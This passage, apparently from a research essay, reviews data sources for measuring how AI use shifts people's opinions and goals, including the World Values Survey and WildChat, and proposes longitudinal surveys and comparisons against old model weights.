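The onion-sharing experiment is again the closest example of measuring the goal gap. It recorded how much people shared and how much agents trained on their play valued sharing. For diversity, the WildChat conversations show what users asked about, but not what they wanted.

Drift in opinions is easier to study, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues has a dated baseline and a control group. Anthropic's record of conversations is much larger but lacks both. General surveys such as the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, offer baselines from before chatbots. They sample different people each time, so they can show that a country has changed but not which individuals changed.

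None of these data sets contains all four measures. A practical start would be to extend surveys that already follow the same people for years, by asking respondents about their AI use and having them choose between outcomes with stated costs. Randomised experiments would still be needed to establish causes.

Changes in AI goals are easier to measure than changes in human goals, at least for models whose developers keep the old weights. A developer can give the same choices to this year's model and to one from three years ago. People can't answer as they would have three years ago, so researchers have to record human goals before the influence they want to study begins.
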